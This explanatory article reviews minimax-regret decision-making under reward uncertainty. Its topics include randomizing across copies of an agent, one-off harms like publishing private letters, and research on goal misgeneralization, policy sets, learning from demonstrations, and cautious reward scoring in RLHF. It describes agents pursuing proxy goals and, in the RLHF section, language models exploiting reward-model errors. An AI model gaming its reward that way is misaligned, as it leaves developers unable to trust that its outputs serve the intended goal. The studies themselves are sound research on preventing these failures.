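The results above concern one agent at a time, so applying them to many copies of an agent is an inference. Suppose that 1,000 library branches each run a copy, that the total return is the sum of the branches' returns, and that the same candidate reward function is correct for every branch.

If every copy makes its own draw, the result is close to a fixed split, as it was with a separate coin for each patient. About 625 copies will feature novels, give or take 15, and average regret per branch will be close to 3.75 under either candidate. Independent draws are useful when nobody can assign the copies centrally, because they let identical copies split up without communicating. Otherwise, the copies would all reason the same way and make the same choice.

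If the developer instead makes one draw and installs the selected policy everywhere, all thousand branches get the same outcome. Average regret is then 0 or 10 under the first candidate and 0 or 6 under the second. Expected regret is still 3.75, so the two arrangements are equally good by minimax regret alone. Anyone who also cares about the result after the draw should prefer independent draws.

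Copies share a single draw if they use the same random seed, or if they all take their policy from one training run in which the draw has already happened. A developer who counts on an approximate split therefore has to check that the copies draw independently.

### Acts that need to happen only once

The advantage of independent draws depends on harm growing in proportion to the number of copies that cause it, but the first copy sometimes does most of the harm. For example, each branch might hold a scan of the same archive, which may contain private letters. Once one branch publishes its scan, anyone can copy any letters in it, so publication by other branches adds little harm.

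If each of 1,000 copies independently publishes with probability 1%, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996%. To keep the overall chance at 1%, each copy's probability would have to be about one in 100,000.

To illustrate the effect on regret, suppose that under the first candidate reward function, publishing is worth 1 for each branch that publishes. Under the second, publishing has no value, and the first publication causes a loss of 5,000.

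| How the copies decide | Expected regret, first candidate | Expected regret, second candidate | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None publishes | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Each publishes with probability 1% | 990 | 4,999.8 | 4,999.8 |
| Each publishes with probability 0.022% | 999.8 | 999.8 | 999.8 |
| One shared draw, publishing with probability 1/6 | 833 | 833 | 833 |
| All publish | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

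Even with the best publishing probability, independent randomization lowers worst-case regret by only about 0.2, because each copy can publish only rarely without exposing the whole group to the loss. A fixed split is no better, since a single publishing branch causes all the damage. The shared draw, which was the worse arrangement for the front page, now has the lowest worst-case expected regret.

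Even so, the shared draw is not a sensible way to handle the letters. If the second candidate is right, it causes the disaster with a probability of one in six, in exchange for a 17% reduction in worst-case expected regret, which applies only before the draw. The benefit also shrinks as the disaster gets worse. With a loss of 1,000,000 instead of 5,000, the shared draw would publish with a probability of about 0.1% and lower worst-case expected regret by only 1, from 1,000 to 999. Minimax regret then recommends almost never publishing, provided that the designers have entered the true size of the loss.

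The calculation goes wrong if designers model each deployment separately, because no single agent's reward function depends on what the other copies have done. A Markov decision process can represent a one-off disaster for one agent by including a state in which the disaster has already happened. With many copies, the designers have to treat the whole group as one agent. Otherwise, each copy may follow a policy that looks reasonable by itself while the group almost certainly causes the disaster. When one occurrence of an action is enough to cause the disaster, prohibiting the action is easier to justify than allowing it with a small probability.

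### The cost of being unpredictable

Randomizing also makes an agent harder to explain and to check. Grand-Clément asks how anyone would explain to practitioners a medical policy that draws a treatment at random each time a patient is in the same condition. Rigter and colleagues favour fixing a policy in advance for safety-critical work because regulators have to examine it before use. A stochastic policy can formally meet that requirement, since its probabilities are fixed, but its rare actions are hard to find by testing. An action with a probability of 1% fails to appear in 100 independent trials 37% of the time, and testers need about 300 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

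Drawing a policy once, before deployment, avoids much of this, because testers can examine it like any other deterministic policy and users can learn what to expect. But the developer then deploys a policy whose largest regret is 6 or 10, and the draw doesn't make that policy any safer. Drawing a policy each day keeps realized regret closer to 3.75, but the agent loses this predictability.

If unpredictability lowers the reward by the same amount c under every candidate, designers can treat it like the fixed cost of running two treatments. In the original library problem, randomizing is worthwhile if c is below 2.25. With the (7, 4) compromise available, the limit falls to 0.43, and with the (7, 3) compromise there is no reason to randomize even if c is zero. The case for a stochastic policy is therefore strongest when the agent makes many small decisions, the rewards share a scale, nobody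 has found a good compromise and no feedback is available.

Designers may be able to get feedback by asking the user. Regan and Boutilier use minimax regret mainly to choose which reward to ask about next, with questions of the form "is this reward at least b?" The library agent could ask whether a day of local history is worth at least 0.3. Either answer would identify the right candidate and reduce regret to zero, while the best mixture only reduces it from 6 to 3.75.

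## Experiments with planning and learning agents

The library agent is only a calculation. In the closest experiments, researchers have trained agents to minimize their largest regret, prepared sets of policies for uncertain environments, or weighed many candidate reward functions in a single vote. None of these studies deployed an agent that randomizes across candidate objectives to hedge.

### Training on the levels with the most regret

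An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its designers have stated the right one. Suppose a mouse in a computer maze gets a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, and the cheese is in the top left corner of nearly every training maze. The mouse may learn to go to the corner, which fails when the cheese is somewhere else. Researchers call this failure *goal misgeneralization* and call reaching the corner a *proxy goal*.

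*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tests whether training on regret prevents goal misgeneralization. The states are *levels*, each with its own arrangement of walls, mouse and cheese. A level is *distinguishing* if an agent can pursue the proxy goal perfectly there and still do badly on the true one. The true reward function is known throughout, and the uncertainty is about which levels the agent will meet after training.

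The usual training method, *domain randomization*, draws levels from a fixed distribution. The name refers to randomizing levels, not to hedging by randomizing actions. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in those levels and nothing in the rest, so its average return is within 0.01 of the best possible. Training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum can therefore produce this mouse, which may fail in every later level if all of them are distinguishing.

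Regret-based training adds an *adversary*, a second program that picks the levels in which the agent currently has the most regret. The corner-seeking mouse has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and a regret of nearly 1 when the cheese is somewhere else within reach. The adversary therefore keeps choosing levels with the cheese outside the corner until the mouse learns to go to the cheese.

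In theory, minimizing maximum regret works whatever levels the agent later faces. Because the agent sees the whole level, a single policy can act optimally in every level, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε in each level, and therefore average regret of at most ε on any distribution of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within ε of optimal on every distribution must be within ε of minimax regret.

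The experiments used three kinds of maze on a 13 × 13 grid. The share of distinguishing levels in the training distribution ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as baselines.

| Environment | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that domain randomization needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys, including surplus ones | About 10% |

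The simpler of two adversaries sampled levels from the training distribution and stored the 4,096 with the highest estimated regret. The other, called ACCEL, also made small random edits to stored levels, so it could turn one useful level into many similar ones. In the environment where the cheese was usually in the corner, both adversaries prevented misgeneralization when only 1% of levels were distinguishing. ACCEL with exact regret calculations prevented it in all three environments at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested. Regret-based training took roughly twice as long as domain randomization.

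Training fell short of the theory mainly because an adversary cannot select levels it never encounters and because, in the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. Most of the regret-based methods also failed when the share of distinguishing levels in the training distribution was too low. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues let the edits move the cheese freely, ACCEL could prevent misgeneralization even when the training distribution had no distinguishing levels.

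Regret is also hard to estimate because it depends on the best possible return in a level. In practice, the adversary used the highest return the agent had ever achieved in that level. If the agent has never opened the few chests in a level, this return is too low, and a level with high regret appears to have low regret. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization on the keys-and-chests task. The exact calculation avoids the problem by comparing 21,600 orders of collecting keys and chests in each level, which is possible only because the mazes are small.

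Maximin training failed altogether. Some mazes have no path to the cheese, so every policy scores zero in them. A maximin adversary can choose those mazes every time, and the agent learns nothing. Every policy also has zero regret in these mazes, so an adversary that seeks high regret soon discards them.

The agents could use stochastic policies, and the training method slightly rewarded varied actions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not measure the effect of randomizing. It offered no advantage in their main setting, because one deterministic policy can already reach zero regret there. Randomizing would help if the mouse could not see the cheese and had time to search only one of two places, because choosing by coin toss would halve its largest expected regret.

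Abdel Sadek and colleagues also do not address the library agent's problem. They assume that designers can supply the correct reward in the distinguishing levels, where the candidate reward functions would disagree, and leave uncertainty about the true goal in those levels to future work.

### Selecting from a set of policies

Designers who are unsure which environment an agent will face can prepare several policies, π₁ to πₖ. How this relates to randomization depends on when the agent's policy is chosen.

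Drawn at random: max over s of [sum over i of pᵢ × R(πᵢ, s)]

Selected once s is known: max over s of [min over i of R(πᵢ, s)]

For the library agent's two one-sided policies, the first figure is 3.75 at best and the second is zero. The second figure cannot exceed the first for the same set, because the smallest of several numbers is never above their average. The difference between the two figures is the value of information.

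*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* studies how to prepare a small set of policies and select one after observing the environment. Its motivating example is a rescue team that trains for a few plans, surveys the disaster area and then picks the plan that best fits what it finds. The paper's algorithm, KAPS, searches for the best way to group the possible environments and the best shared policy for each group. It considers only deterministic policies that depend on the current situation, so it has a finite number to search.

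The experiments covered 13 problems of six kinds. In most of the kinds described, the uncertainty was about how the environment behaves, but in the maintenance problem it was about the costs of labour and materials, and therefore the rewards. KAPS was first limited to one policy so that it could be compared with five other methods, with five minutes for each run. The five included planning methods that Ahmed and colleagues published in 2013 and 2017 and a later one from Rigter and colleagues. These planning methods all search for a single policy, and all had been tested on the disaster-rescue problem.

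| Problem | What is uncertain | Lowest largest regret, other methods | Largest regret, KAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster rescue, smaller version | Layout of the area | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Taxi | Reliability of passengers | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Cliff walking | Wind | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Maintenance, smallest version | Costs of labour and materials | 555 | 555 |
| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 | Position of holes | 1.00 | 1.00 |

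KAPS had the lowest regret, or tied for it, on 11 of the 13 problems, but beat every other method on only three. Its clearer advantage was in proving its answers optimal, which it did on nine problems. The only other method that could prove optimality did so on three.

The largest gain came from adding a second policy to select from, which reduced regret to zero on the frozen lake and in a power-management problem, and substantially in the other kinds of problem. These figures measure the benefit of learning which environment is real before acting, so they are not evidence that a random draw helps.

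The paper leaves randomized policies to future work and suggests that excluding them matters little on these benchmarks, because small sets of deterministic policies already have very low regret. That reasoning applies only when the agent can choose a policy from the set after the uncertainty is resolved. On the frozen lake, the best single deterministic policy has a maximum regret of 1.00, while a set of two has zero regret, so at least one of the two is optimal in each of the seven layouts. If the agent had to choose between them by a fair coin toss, without knowing the layout, its expected regret in each layout would be at most half that of the worse policy. The game's usual reward is 1 for reaching the far side and 0 otherwise, so no regret can exceed 1, and the coin toss would lower the maximum expected regret from 1.00 to 0.5 or less. The paper does not report this comparison, but its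 results imply a large gain from randomizing on this problem.

An agent may also have to find out which environment it is in while acting. In *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) prepare a set of policies in advance and let the agent switch between them as evidence accumulates. The agent knows the rewards but not the transition probabilities. Unlike KAPS, this approach allows each policy to be stochastic.

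The motivating example is an actuator, a part that moves a machine, with an unknown amount of slip p between 0 and 1. A controller picks a calibration c from nine evenly spaced values, and the actuator succeeds with probability 1 − (p − c)².

| Calibrations to select from | Largest regret |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1/2, 1 | 1/16 |
| 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 1 | 1/64 |

Selection helps here, but drawing the calibration c at random would not. If c is random, the expected value of (p − c)² is the squared distance from p to the average calibration plus the variance of c. Randomizing therefore only adds variance, and no mixture can improve on the compromise of using the middle calibration.

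Engelen and colleagues define the regret of a set as if the agent always used the set's best member. They acknowledge that this leaves out what it takes to identify that member. An agent that learns as it acts makes its first choices before it has much evidence, so 1/16 and 1/64 are not guarantees about those choices.

### Hedging over many rounds

A learner's *cumulative regret* is the difference between the true reward of the best action and that of the action it chose, summed over all rounds. *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) bounds this sum for a learner that never sees a reward. In each round, the learner picks an action from a menu and then sees one action that an expert considers best, but it does not find out whether its own choice was equally good.

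Uncertainty here is about the reward function itself, as in the library. With a finite list of N candidates and a demonstrator who never errs, the method is a weighted vote:

1. Each candidate starts with a weight of 1/N.
2. The learner takes the action that the largest total weight of candidates rates as optimal.
3. After the demonstration, it deletes every candidate that rates the demonstrated action as suboptimal.
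4. It doubles the weight of every remaining candidate that rates the learner's own action as suboptimal.

The total weight never rises. The learner's action had at least as many weighted votes as the demonstrated one, so step 3 removes at least as much weight as step 4 adds. The true candidate is never deleted, and its weight doubles with each mistake the learner makes. After M mistakes that weight is 2ᴹ/N, which cannot exceed the total of 1, so M is at most log₂ N. With 1,000 candidates, the learner makes at most nine mistakes, however many rounds it plays.

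Joshi and colleagues had proved a bound of this order for finite lists. Dewasurendra extends it to continuous families of reward functions by approximating the family at many levels of precision and combining the votes of all the approximations. If the reward is a weighted sum of d features, cumulative regret is at most about (4.6d + 3) times the largest possible loss from a single choice, regardless of the number of rounds. For ten features, the multiple is about 49.

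Dewasurendra ran two tests. In the first, which had 512 rounds and two actions, an adversary chose situations where the learner would currently make its largest error. The second used film ratings from MovieLens, a recommendation site. For each of ten users, Dewasurendra fitted a reward function and hid part of it. The learner then chose from ten films in each of 256 rounds, with the user's highest-rated film as the demonstration.

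| Test | Method | Mean cumulative regret |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial situations | Vote at many levels of precision | 2.07 |
| Adversarial situations | Vote at one coarse level | 88.92 |
| Adversarial situations | Vote at one finer level | 21.32 |
| Film ratings | Vote at many levels of precision | 3.53 |
| Film ratings | Always choose the highest-rated film | 14.82 |
| Film ratings | Learner that estimates one reward function | 7.74 |

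In the second test, the vote had lower regret than the highest-rated films for all ten users, and lower regret than the other learner for seven. The test measured regret against the fitted reward function, so the results do not show that users would have been happier with the vote's choices.

A learner can have a small cumulative regret and still have a very large regret in one choice. In the adversarial test, the cumulative regret of 2.07 over 512 rounds averages 0.004 per round, but the learner could have incurred most of it in the first two or three rounds. A bound on the total offers little protection if the first mistake is irreversible. The minimax-regret rule for a single choice limits expected regret in that choice, before the learner has seen any demonstrations.

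"Hedging" in Dewasurendra's title means spreading weight over candidate reward functions. The learner's vote then selects one action without randomization, and neither test compares it with a randomized version. An example in the paper shows how the two could differ. The learner faces d separate yes-or-no questions, and each demonstration reveals the answer to only one of them. Any deterministic learner can be wrong every time and lose d in total. A learner that tosses a fair coin for each question has an expected loss of at most d/2, and Dewasurendra proves that no learner can guarantee less. Randomizing halves worst-case expected regret here, just as it does for a bettor who may choose either colour from an urn of unknown composition.

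One of the paper's corollaries does use a random draw. After m rounds, the learner can pick one of its m past policies with equal probability and use it in a new situation. The expected regret of this choice is the average regret of those policies, so dividing a bound on their total regret by m gives a bound for the new situation. This assumes that situations keep arriving from the same distribution. The draw does not protect the learner against the worst reward function before it has seen any demonstrations.

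### Replacing an uncertain reward with one score

Developers of language models usually handle uncertainty about rewards differently. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, developers train a reward model to predict these people's preferences, and the language model learns to write answers that score well. A penalty with strength β keeps the language model close to its earlier behaviour. The language model can learn to exploit errors in the reward model, so some developers train several reward models and treat answers as unreliable when the models' scores for them differ.

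Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that three common ways of combining the scores are special or limiting cases of one formula. If r is the uncertain reward for an answer, the cautious adjusted score is

−β × log(expected value of e^(−r/β))

This quantity approaches the average score as β grows and the lowest score as β shrinks towards zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it is lower than the average by the variance divided by 2β.

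If eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 1 and the other two give it 0, the average score is 0.8 and the variance is 0.16.

| β | Adjusted score | Average minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.792 | 0.792 |
| 1 | 0.705 | 0.720 |
| 0.1 | 0.161 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.016 | −7.2 |

At the smallest β, the variance formula gives a score far below any of the ten models' scores. Hahami and colleagues point out this weakness but still recommend the formula as a default for small groups of reward models, because a handful of scores is too few to estimate anything more detailed. Their contribution is mathematical, and they cite earlier experiments as evidence that caution reduces exploitation of the reward model. Some of those experiments also found that reward models can share the same errors.

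The trained language model chooses its answers at random because training penalises departures from its earlier behaviour. This penalty makes the best policy stochastic even when the reward is known exactly, so the randomness is not a hedge against uncertainty about the reward.

Scoring each answer separately also hides any benefit from mixing answers. Suppose two reward models are equally credible. Answer X scores 1 under the first and 0 under the second, and answer Y does the opposite. With β = 0.1, each has an adjusted score of about 0.07, so a fair draw between them also averages 0.07. But the draw has an expected reward of 0.5 under either model. The average adjusted score doesn't reflect this because the adversary can favour one reward model when judging X and the other when judging Y. An answer that scores 0.1 under both models would rank above X and Y, although the draw's expected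 reward is five times as high.
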